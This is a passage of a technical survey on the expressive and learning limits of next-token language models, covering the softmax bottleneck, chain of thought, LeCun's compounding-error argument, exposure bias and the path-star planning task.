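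Human writing contains texts of this kind, because people don't always write things in the order they worked them out. Someone can choose two large primes, multiply them, and write the product before the factors. Writing this text is easy, but predicting the factors from the product requires factoring, which is believed to be hard. If the factors came first, each digit of the product would be easy to compute.

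Lin and colleagues compare three alternatives to the ordinary next-token model, each of which lacks one of its conveniences. The table's last column shows which sets of texts a model can distinguish by giving positive probability to exactly those texts.

| Model | Compact | Fast to score a text | Fast to sample | Sets of texts it can single out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token model | yes | yes | yes | some, but not all, of those with a fast membership test |
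| Energy-based model | yes | yes, up to a constant | no | all those with a fast membership test |
| Next-token model with hidden text | yes | no | yes | all those whose members have a short, quickly checked proof (NP) |
| Lookup model | no | yes | yes | any |

An energy-based model scores whole texts, as in the formula example, and can represent anything that a compact next-token model can. Turning a score into a probability requires dividing it by the sum of the scores of all texts, which is usually infeasible to compute, so sampling and training are harder. In pilot experiments by Lin and colleagues, such models predicted held-out text worse than comparable next-token models. A hybrid that multiplied a trained next-token model's probability for a text by a learned correction did better, and slightly but significantly improved perplexity in every setting they tried, with two kinds of network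 and three datasets.

A model with hidden text, or latent variables, writes some tokens that the reader never sees. It can generate a hidden assignment first, then a visible formula that the assignment satisfies. This makes sampling easy, but computing the probability of a visible text means summing over all the hidden texts that could have led to it. Hidden text adds no power if it comes after the visible text. Lookup models, which store answers in advance, can represent any distribution over texts up to a given length, but the table grows exponentially with that length.

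### The width of the output layer

A transformer condenses the text so far into a vector of D numbers, and its output layer holds a vector of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the two vectors is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. D is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

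A model's logits form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. Each row is a weighted sum of the same D patterns, so the table has rank at most D. The softmax converts logits to log-probabilities by subtracting the same number from every logit in a row, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the true log-probabilities have a rank above D + 1, no setting of the parameters can match them exactly. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) credit this result, called the softmax bottleneck, to Yang and colleagues (2018).

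In an extreme case, D = 1 and there are three tokens, whose output vectors are the single numbers −1, 0 and 1. A positive context number makes the third token the most likely, and a negative one makes the first the most likely. The middle token's probability can never exceed 1/3, even in a context where people always write that token.

This problem disappears at D = 2. The output vectors can then lie on a circle, and a context vector that points at one of them makes that token the most probable. Lengthening the context vector raises the token's probability smoothly from an equal share towards 1. Godey and Artzi prove that for any D of at least 2, a model can give the most probable token in every context almost exactly its correct probability. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) extend this to the top m tokens, and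 find that even a random output layer can represent their probabilities accurately for fairly large m. The remaining errors are in the probabilities of the many improbable tokens, which matter more for sampling than for greedy decoding.

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested how much the rank limit worsens the fit to real text. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, and counted which tokens followed each one. Izzo then fitted these frequencies with a table of logits whose only constraint was a rank of 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. This table matched the frequencies much more closely than any trained Pythia model did, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. On these contexts, something other than rank kept the trained models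 from matching the frequencies. Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training, so the test covers only a small part of what a model must predict, and the required rank might rise with more contexts.

Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer mainly hinders training. The error signal from the whole vocabulary must pass back through the output layer to reach the rest of the network. In five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, the output layer removed 95 to 99% of the signal's magnitude. Godey and Artzi then trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each that differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. Every increase in rank lowered the loss, and the rank-4,096 model matched the rank-32 model's final loss after one-sixteenth of the training data.

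A lower rank also restricts what a model can represent, so this experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Godey and Artzi therefore invented a language in which every text is one randomly chosen symbol, repeated. A transformer with suitable weights can predict it almost perfectly after the first symbol. They trained one with D = 576. It learned the pattern with small vocabularies, but with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried.

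### A fixed amount of computation per token

A transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a long calculation. Each layer can do a lot of work in parallel, but the number of sequential steps is fixed. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that nearly all known results place transformers that answer immediately within a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems, however long the input. The class includes multiplication and sorting.

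Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and a text lists n swaps of two cups. Finding the ball at the end is complete for the class NC¹, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. Most researchers believe NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can name the right cup immediately for every n. A transformer that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to look up the previous position and the current swap at each step.

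The limit is mild for this problem. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so a thousand swaps need only about ten rounds. A model with dozens of layers may be able to do that many. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for problems such as predicting the output of an arbitrary program after a given number of steps.

Researchers call the written intermediate steps a chain of thought. The table shows how the number of steps affects what a transformer can compute from an input of length n. It combines results from *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026), *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, whose technical assumptions differ somewhat.

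| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| Up to about log n | no larger class of problems |
| In proportion to n | NC¹-complete problems, such as the cups |
| Polynomial in n | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (P) |
| Unlimited | anything that a computer can compute |

Much of this goes back to Feng and colleagues (2023) and to William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. Feng and colleagues showed that a transformer of fixed depth can solve problems that need many sequential steps if it writes out intermediate steps. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) restate Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds. A transformer can reproduce r steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing a number of tokens proportional to r. Conversely, a Turing machine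 can simulate a transformer writing r tokens in roughly r² + n² steps, where n is the input length, because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones.

Le and colleagues add that a transformer can solve strictly more problems if it can write even slightly more tokens. For example, some problems require more than any fixed multiple of n tokens, but a transformer can solve them with about n¹·⁰¹. The proof starts from the classical theorem that computers with more time can solve more problems, which implies that a transformer can solve some problems with t⁹ tokens that it cannot solve with t. If a small increase in tokens gained nothing, one could pad inputs with blank symbols to show that the next small increase gained nothing either, and so on until this contradicted the difference between t and t⁹.

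These proofs use idealised transformers, whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text and whose attention averages evenly over the best-matching tokens. A transformer can also get more sequential steps without writing text, by running its layers in a loop. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that such a transformer can carry out any deterministic computation that written steps allow, in the same number of iterations.

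Intermediate text changes which distributions over final answers a model can produce. If the model writes reasoning r before its answer, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) · P(answer | question, r)

A transformer can easily compute each factor on the right-hand side even if no transformer could produce the left-hand side in one step. In the cups problem, a model that can't follow the swaps in one step may have to give each cup a probability of 0.2. If it writes the positions down correctly, the sum gives the correct cup a probability of 1.

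This matters for the joint probability of human text because people often leave out their working. A puzzle book may print a list of swaps followed directly by the correct cup. The true next-token probability of that cup is then close to 1, which a transformer may be unable to represent. A system that writes its reasoning and then hides it can still produce the printed text with the right frequency. This is the hidden-text model that Lin and colleagues describe, and it has the same drawback, since computing the probability of an answer requires summing over every possible chain of reasoning.

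But written reasoning does not remove the difficulty with satisfiability. When a user supplies the formula, the reasoning has to come after it, so the model can't choose a solution first and then write a formula to fit. A model that reasons for a polynomial number of steps is still a polynomial-time procedure, and such a procedure cannot solve every formula under Lin and colleagues' assumption.

### What existence leaves open

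All these results concern whether suitable parameters exist. Even if they do, training may not find them, as the language of repeated symbols illustrates. In Izzo's comparison on real text, the model's next-token probabilities were almost identical to the frequencies in the training data for 20% of the sampled contexts, with a total variation distance of at most 0.0056, but were far from them for others. Some of that difference is harmless or even useful, since a good model should not copy its sample exactly. In a comparison of repeated training runs, the larger models were closer to each other than to the data, so the difference is not just an accident of training.

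The amount of data needed may not be the main obstacle. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study teacher forcing on examples that show every reasoning step. For a transformer with L layers and W parameters, the number of examples sufficient for accurate final answers grows in proportion to L · W · log((T + T′)W), where T is the length of the input and T′ the number of written steps. With a billion parameters, increasing T + T′ from a thousand tokens to a million raises this number by only a quarter. No other learning method can do much better in the worst case. The theorem assumes idealised attention and a network that reproduces every step of the training examples. Yang and colleagues do not analyse how much computation it would take to find such a network.

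## Whether small errors ruin long texts

If training does not find the right probabilities, a model will be slightly wrong at many tokens, and Yann LeCun's best-known argument is that this is fatal in a long text. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and nothing ever brings it back. A text of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

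If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, and one wrong token ruins the text, a 200-token text fails 87% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that half of all texts have failed by about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and by about 700 tokens at 0.1%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes this length only ten times greater.

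LeCun presented the formula again in September 2025, on a slide where he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He assumed on the slide that errors are independent, which he had called "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

### What the formula assumes

The argument can in fact do without independence. Write eₜ for the probability that token t makes the text wrong, given that it was right until then. For any way of writing,

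P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

The probability that a text has no errors tends to zero if the error rates eₜ add up to infinity, the same condition that decides whether a predictor ever stops. A constant rate of 0.01 meets this condition. A rate of 0.01/t does too, but the probability then falls so slowly that a text of 200 tokens still has a 94% chance of having no errors. The important question is therefore whether the rate stays above some fixed level as the text grows. Dependence between errors can lower the rate. If errors averaged two per 200 tokens but came in runs of ten, about 82% of texts that long would have none.

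The formula applies equally to a person who makes an irreparable mistake in one word out of a hundred, so it is not specific to next-token prediction.

The argument also needs a criterion for which texts are right. If a text must match a reference word for word, even a perfect model nearly always fails. For example, if texts are sequences of fair coin tosses, a perfect model reproduces a given text of 200 tosses with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, although no sequence is wrong. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) instead accepts any output within a set tolerance of the reference. LeCun's "set of correct answers" also allows for many answers, but then e depends heavily on the task, since a story can have more acceptable continuations than a proof.

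Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption of a constant rate. They divide a text into k "key" tokens, which depend on distant context or on facts, and n − k others, which the nearby words largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. A text of 200 tokens would have 18 of these key tokens. If only key tokens can go wrong, each with a 1% chance, the text fails 17% of the time. If their share stays at 9%, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, and a text of 2,000 tokens fails 84% of the time. The fall is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues propose as a hypothesis. Their evidence that the share of key tokens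 is stable counts against this, since a stable share means that the number grows in proportion to length. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

They also argue that compounding errors cannot explain why majority voting works. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. But even if each attempt is right 13% of the time, as in LeCun's example, the right answer can still be the most common one if the wrong answers are scattered.

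The last assumption is that errors are permanent. Suppose a model detects and repairs half its errors as soon as it makes them. The effective error rate falls to 0.005 per token, and the failure probability falls from 0.87 to 0.63. The probability of success still decays exponentially with length, because each error has only one chance of repair. Miranda suggests testing a two-state model in which a text is either on track or off track and can get back on track at any later token. If an on-track text leaves with probability 0.01 per token and an off-track text returns with probability 0.1, long texts are off track 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1) = about 9% of the time, whatever their length.

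| Assumption | Failure at 200 tokens | Failure at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 1%, no repair | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Immediate repair of half the errors | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Only key tokens fail, 9% of the text | 17% | 84% |
| Only key tokens fail, and k grows as √n | 17% | 44% |
| A 10% chance of repair at every later token | 9% | 9% |

In the last row, a text counts as right if it has no unrepaired errors at the end. This suits a calculation in which only the final answer matters. If every line must be correct, the repaired errors still count.

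### Writing after one's own mistakes

The token losses add up to the loss of the whole text, so training does act on the joint probability of a sequence, contrary to another objection LeCun made on the podcast. But teacher forcing never makes the model continue its own writing, including its mistakes, which it has to do when it generates a text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

The forum discussion *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* gives the example of a model that, while analysing a chess game, writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books seldom contain this mistake, so the model has had little training in continuing after it, and it chooses its next moves as if the queen were gone. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, go further and argue that teacher forcing never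 teaches a model to recover from its mistakes.

Language models can sometimes recover from their errors. People correct themselves in writing, and a model that predicts such passages well has learned something about how to correct mistakes. One reply in the forum discussion points out that models can write a wrong intermediate answer, revise it and finish with the right one. The probability of a wrong answer therefore need not rise steadily with length, but this doesn't show how often models recover. Arbuzov and colleagues describe such corrections as routine in modern models but do not measure their frequency.

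There is some experimental evidence of exposure bias in arithmetic. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, so 47 × 83 must end in 1 because 7 × 3 = 21. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) found that two models often got this digit wrong when they generated the whole product, but did better when given the correct earlier digits. One explanation in the paper is that a wrong digit leads the model to continue as it would in a wrong calculation.

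An exact model of human text might also make more errors after a first one. A calculation that already contains a mistake is more likely to come from a careless writer, so another mistake is more likely to follow. A rise in errors after an error therefore does not by itself show that the model has the wrong joint distribution, though it is a problem for anyone who wants the correct answer.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this feedback with a simple recurrence. If the first step fails 1% of the time and each error adds one percentage point to the failure rate of later steps, the rate reaches about 7% at step 200. The paper offers the recurrence as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

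Another argument in the forum discussion, which does not rely on correctness, is that texts sampled from an imperfect model become exponentially less probable, under the true distribution, than human texts of the same length. This is not always true. If the language consists of fair coin tosses and the model gives heads a probability of 0.57, every text of 1,000 tosses still has a true probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A decoder that favours probable tokens can even produce texts that are more probable than typical human ones. The original poster also replies that a text with a low joint probability need not be incoherent, because coherence depends on whether each step follows sensibly from the last.

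### When errors grow with length

LeCun's formula gives the share of texts without a fatal error. Older research on imitation learning counts the errors in a text instead. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded examples. Next-token prediction is a form of imitation learning in which the experts are human writers and the actions are tokens.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound on total error that grows with the square of the text's length. Suppose a model errs with probability ε per step when it follows the expert's history. The probability that it makes its first error at any given step is at most about ε, and every later step may then go wrong as well. Summed over n steps, this gives a bound on the expected number of errors proportional to n²ε, rather than nε.

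The bound is tight up to a constant. For example, the correct sequence might repeat its first token, 0 or 1, forever, while the model copies the previous token but flips it with probability 0.001. When the model is given the correct previous tokens, it makes 0.1 errors per 100 tokens on average. When it is given its own output, it averages 4.7 errors in the first 100 tokens, because one flip makes every token wrong until the next flip. Over the first 200 tokens it averages 17.7 errors, nearly four times as many. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes the formula behind these numbers from earlier work.

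In their remedy, DAgger, the model acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the model reaches, and the model is trained again with these answers added to the training data. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with only a small, fixed amount of damage, the total damage grows only in proportion to n. For language models, people would have to continue a huge number of flawed machine-written texts.

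Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary training with the log loss can avoid the growth without such data. Suppose that one of M candidate models is exactly right, that the expert always chooses the same action in the same situation, and that each complete text receives a score between 0 and 1. After training on N texts, the model's average score falls short of the expert's by at most

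8 · log(2M / δ) / N

except with probability δ. The length of the texts does not appear.

The proof uses the fact that the model and the expert have written the same text until they first disagree. The probability that they disagree anywhere is therefore the same whether one follows the expert's text or the model's, and minimising the log loss on the expert's texts makes this probability small. For a given number of training texts, LeCun's e has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the texts get longer. This guarantee does not apply to a model that trains on short texts and then writes long ones.

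The guarantee also requires the model to use the same parameters at every position, as a transformer does; with separate parameters, log M grows with length. If each token is scored separately, the maximum total score and the possible shortfall both grow with length. Because human writers continue the same text in different ways, the shortfall can shrink as slowly as 1/√N, a rate at which reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many texts. This simple form of the bound also doesn't give useful numbers for a large network. With a billion 16-bit parameters, log M is about 11 billion, and the bound falls below 1 only after about 90 billion training texts.

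In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not increase the shortfall. Their results for text generation with transformers were mostly similar but more mixed.

### When no available model is exactly right

A fixed-size transformer may be unable to represent some of the probabilities in human text, such as that of an answer printed without its working. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when none of the candidate models is exactly right. They ask for a guarantee of the form

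D²(learned model, truth) ≤ C · D²(best candidate, truth) + sampling error

D² is the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole texts. It is zero if they agree, and when it is small, even a judge who knows both distributions can rarely tell their texts apart. The best candidate's distance is the error due to an imperfect set of models. The sampling error shrinks to zero as the training data grow. The approximation factor, C, accounts for the additional error due to the training method. If C is 1, enough data leads to a model as good as the best candidate.

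For the log loss, C can grow in proportion to the length. A small example shows why. Suppose 999 texts in 1,000 consist of 1,000 fair coin tosses, and the other consists of 1,000 copies of a third token, "edge". There are two candidates:

- Model A always gives heads and tails equal probability, and gives "edge" one chance in a million.
- Model B predicts the edge texts perfectly, but in all other texts it gives heads a probability of 0.57.

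Model A's total variation distance from the true distribution is about 0.001, so its texts are almost perfect, while model B's distance is about 0.97. Training still selects model B because its average excess loss is 9.9 nats per text, compared with 13.8 for model A. Model A's average is higher because each edge text adds nearly 14,000 nats to its loss. More data would not change the selection.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a constant C is possible in principle. The ρ-estimator achieves this by comparing candidates using the ratio of the probabilities they give to whole texts, and by limiting how much any one text can count. In the example, the edge texts would no longer determine which candidate is chosen. But the method requires searching for the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large models.

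They also prove that for methods like next-token prediction, which minimise a sum of losses over single tokens, the squared distance can exceed the best candidate's by a factor proportional to length, however much data is used. The proof is a limited guide to real models because its candidates, unlike transformers, use separate parameters for each position, and because the best candidate's squared distance is only 2⁻ⁿ. Multiplying that by n leaves a negligible error in any long text, so the theorem establishes the factor but does not show that the error does serious damage.

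The problem may stay hard even without token losses. For a simplified class of models with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a factor that grows much more slowly than some power of the length. But with a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the linear factor by any chosen constant.

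### Drift in generated text

Errors can also show up as a gradual change in how uncertain the model is. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes how Braverman and colleagues (2019) measured this by having models generate long texts and recording the average entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position. For a perfect model, this entropy should stay level because the model's own texts have the same distribution as human ones, but it rose with length, even in models with low perplexity. The right baseline is the model's entropy at the same position in human text, which may also change a little as the context grows.

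Braverman and colleagues corrected the drift by adjusting the model's distribution with a single number, χ:

new probability of x ∝ Q(x) · exp(−χ · log Q(x)) = Q(x)¹⁻ᵡ

The method sets χ so that the original model gives generated texts the same average log probability as human texts. A negative χ makes probable texts more probable and so lowers the entropy. Suppose a model of the toy language gives ab a probability of 0.40 and ba and bb 0.30 each, when the true figures are 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. Setting χ to −0.57 raises each probability to the power 1.57 and, after rescaling, restores the true figures. The method corrects the overall level of uncertainty but not every error behind it. If the model had instead given ba 0.36 and bb 0.24, no value of χ could have restored the true figures, because only χ = 1 makes ba and bb equal, and it makes ab equal to them as well.

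### Training on generated sequences

Energy-Based Fine-Tuning, the method of Jelassi and colleagues, corrects many features of the text at once. It starts from a trained model and repeats these steps:

1. Take a prompt and its reference continuation from the data.
2. Let the model generate several continuations of the same length.
3. Use a frozen copy of the original model to turn each text into a vector of features.
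4. Reward generated continuations whose vectors resemble the reference's, and penalise those that resemble the other generated ones.
5. Adjust the model to make highly rewarded continuations more likely.

Without the penalty, the model could earn a high reward by writing one good continuation every time. The penalty means the model does best when the average features of its text match those of real continuations. If the features are rich enough, only the true distribution achieves this for every prompt.

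The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on programming questions. Ordinary fine-tuning continues next-token training on the reference solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards the model for programs that pass their tests. Lower figures are better in the two loss columns.

| Training | Loss on reference text | Feature mismatch | Solved by greedy decoding | Solved in at least one of 16 attempts |
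|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| Energy-Based Fine-Tuning | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5% | 75.2% |

Energy-Based Fine-Tuning solved about as many problems as reinforcement learning, without using any tests, and matched the reference texts much better. In translation, it also had a lower loss than either alternative. Reinforcement learning improved the model's answers while moving it away from the reference distribution, so a model can solve more problems without matching that distribution better.

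It is less clear that the gains come from reducing exposure bias. The loss in the table is measured with true text as the context, so exposure bias plays no part in it, yet Energy-Based Fine-Tuning improved it more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Some of the advantage may come from more effective optimisation. On raw code without instructions, the two methods ended with almost identical losses and feature mismatches, so these measures cannot explain why Energy-Based Fine-Tuning solved 52.4% of problems in one sampled attempt and ordinary fine-tuning solved 46.7%.

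Energy-based fine-tuning used generated continuations of only eight tokens in training, but its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning in feature mismatch grew in longer texts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the mismatch rises with length. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), an online summary by Jelassi and colleagues, treats this rise as a failure of the model, but their paper notes that part of it would occur even in a perfect model because longer texts vary more. They have tested the method only on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and each update is slower than in ordinary fine-tuning.

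### How to detect accumulating error

The simplest test uses automatically checkable tasks whose steps stay equally hard as the task gets longer, such as tracking a ball under cups through 100 or 200 swaps. If a model succeeds 90% of the time at 100 steps, a constant error rate per step would give 0.9² = 81% at 200. A result of 70% would suggest that errors become more frequent, while 87% would suggest that they become rarer or that the model corrects some of them.

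If problems differ in difficulty, the success curve can flatten even if the model never corrects its errors. For example, if half the problems are trivial and the model gradually fails on the rest, success levels off at 50%. Running many attempts at each problem and plotting a separate curve for each avoids this. Checking the intermediate steps is better still, because final answers alone don't show whether the model made an error and recovered.

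One test for drift in open-ended writing compares the model's next-token entropy on its own texts with its entropy on human texts at the same positions. The model's texts should come from ancestral sampling, because a low temperature or a cut-off for improbable tokens would change the entropy even without drift. A gap that widens with length is a sign of drift, though not necessarily of false statements.

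The most informative test has the model continue the same problem from a correct partial solution, from its own partial solution, and from the correct one with a single mistake inserted, then compares its accuracy on the remaining steps. If the model does well after the correct text and badly after its own, its earlier errors are causing the later ones. Its accuracy after the inserted mistake shows how often it recovers. If it fails even after the correct text, accumulated errors are not the main problem, and training may have failed to teach the step itself, as happens in some path-finding tasks.

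## When next-token training fails to teach the needed step

Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt the assumption in LeCun's formula that a model predicts each token well as long as the text before it is correct. A model with accurate next-token probabilities can still make a mistake while generating text. This is a failure to carry out a plan, and a program that checks the text, backtracks and tries again may be enough to fix it. But training can also leave a model with the wrong probabilities at the step where the plan matters, so that it goes wrong even when all the text before that step is correct.

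### A task with one hard step

Their example, the path-star task, uses a graph in which several arms leave one start node:

```
        3 → 9 → 4
      ↗
    7 → 5 → 1 → 8
      ↘
        2 → 6 → 0
```

The prompt lists the arrows in random order (1→8, 7→2, 9→4, 7→5, 3→9, 6→0, 7→3, 5→1, 2→6), then gives the start node, 7, and the goal, 8. The correct path is 7 5 1 8. The node numbers and the order of the arrows change with each problem, so memorised answers don't help with a new graph.

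The easy way to solve the problem is to work backwards. Only one arrow leads into 8, and it comes from 1. Only one leads into 1, and it comes from 5, which is next to the start. But the answer has to run forwards, so the model must trace this path back before it writes 5.

Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each node from the prompt and the true nodes before it. After 7 5, the next node is the one the arrow from 5 points to, and after 7 5 1, it is the one the arrow from 1 points to. The model can get both right without using the goal, by finding the latest node in the list of arrows and copying the node that follows it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut fails only at the step from 7 to 5, because three arrows leave 7.

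A model that copies arrows and guesses evenly among the three arms has a loss of log 3 = 1.10 nats on the node 5 and zero on the others. The correct probabilities would give a loss of zero everywhere, so the right solution still has the lowest loss, but it is hard to reach by small adjustments. To name 5, the model has to get from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 5, and if either lookup is wrong, the result is no better than a guess. Suppose a longer path needs four lookups, and the network could learn any of ten operations for each. Only one of the 10,000 combinations then lowers the loss, and getting three of the four lookups right doesn't reduce it at all.

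The later nodes could have been an easier place to start learning, since naming 1 takes only one lookup from the goal. But copying is simpler, and the network learns it first. The loss on the later nodes then falls to zero, so they no longer provide a training signal for working backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan offer this as an informal argument.

### What the experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and a Mamba model (a recurrent network) from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 large, which had already been trained on ordinary text. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of a single shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. They also tried two changes to the training.

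With reversed targets, the model writes 8 1 5 7, so it can find each node from the previous one with a single lookup. "Teacherless" training, which other researchers had devised to speed up generation, replaces every true answer token in the model's input with a dummy token. The model must then predict the whole path from the prompt alone, with no revealed nodes to copy from.

The table shows how often GPT-2 large produced exactly the right path. Path length includes the start node.

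| Arms | Path length | Guessing an arm | Ordinary training | Prefix hidden | Targets reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Ordinary training did no better than guessing, even on the smallest graphs. The two models trained from scratch gave similar results, except that they scored zero on the 20-arm graphs even with reversed targets. Hiding the prefix also helped them little. The small transformer solved only the smallest graph this way, and Mamba solved none.

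Accumulated errors can't explain these results, because the small transformer completed paths of up to 40 nodes almost without error when Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first step. A lack of capacity can't explain them either, at least for GPT-2 large on the graphs it solved with the prefix hidden. To write the first node correctly in that setting, the network has to work out the rest of the path internally. During training, its accuracy rose first on the later nodes, as one would expect if it learned to work back from the goal.

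A model that guesses among three arms gives the correct path a probability of 1/3 when the true probability is 1. A beam search of width three would keep all three paths and score them equally. Having the model continue from each arm and keeping the path that ends at 8 would find the answer, so Bachmann and Nagarajan's conclusion that no checking procedure can fix such a model is too strong for this task. But the search is then looking ahead instead of the model, and the computation grows quickly when the graph branches at every node, since ten three-way choices in a row give 59,049 paths.

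### Frydenlund's reply

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that ordinary left-to-right transformers can learn the task after fairly small changes. Frydenlund trained small models from scratch on graphs with two to five arms, and kept generating new graphs so that the models could not memorise them. The original task remained unlearnable even with nine nodes in total. Each of these changes made it learnable, at least on small graphs:

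- masking some tokens of the true prefix, or replacing them with random ones;
- having the model rank all the remaining nodes of the path at each step, instead of naming only the next one;
- naming a random node of the correct arm in the prompt, instead of always naming its last node;
- mixing paths of different lengths;
- training on graphs whose arms have side branches, then testing on plain arms;
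- listing the arrows of each arm in their proper order, though still interleaved with those of other arms.

Frydenlund explains most of these by saying that they break the problem into smaller ones. In the graph above, suppose the prompt may name 5, 1 or 8 as a node the path must contain. The model can choose the correct arm with no lookups if the prompt names 5, one if it names 1, and two if it names 8. A network that handles one of these prompts needs only one more lookup for the next hardest, so partial progress now lowers the loss. In this version the model can still see the true prefix and copy arrows, so the shortcut can't be the whole cause of the failure, and the lack of easier problems matters at least as much.

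Another experiment had the models write extra text before the path, pairing the first node of each arm with its last. Only 4 of 80 runs learned to solve the task. The models found the first and last nodes and sorted them correctly but could not match them, even though matching them involves no choice between arms. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm, and that the task does not really test planning. That conclusion depends partly on what counts as planning, because someone planning a route also has to follow several steps mentally before taking the first, and the models failed to do this.

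None of the changes kept working as the arms grew in length or number. Success also depended on the setup. With a fixed training set and the other original settings, naming a random node worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's result therefore holds for the distribution they studied. A network that solves the problem exists, but next-token training on problems of one fixed shape does not find it. Their wider conjecture, that the same failure occurs in story-writing and other tasks that need foresight, looks weaker. They imagine a novel in which a friend turns traitor and later proves to be a double agent. A model might learn to predict the revelation from the betrayal without learning to plan the betrayal around the revelation. They did not test this, and human writing has much of the variety that helped Frydenlund's models, such as short plots alongside long ones. Still, most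 of Frydenlund's remedies change the training texts or the loss, and developers who want a model to match a given body of text may not know which easier examples that text lacks.

### Tasks with many right answers

A path-star problem has a single answer. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with many answers, which are a closer test of whether a model has learned a distribution. Its motivating example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question, because the punchline connects shoes with spies.

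In the simplest of the four tasks, each training text is a triple that names two children and then the parent they share. The model never receives a list of families, so it has to infer them from these texts. It then has to write new triples, and its score is the share that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another.

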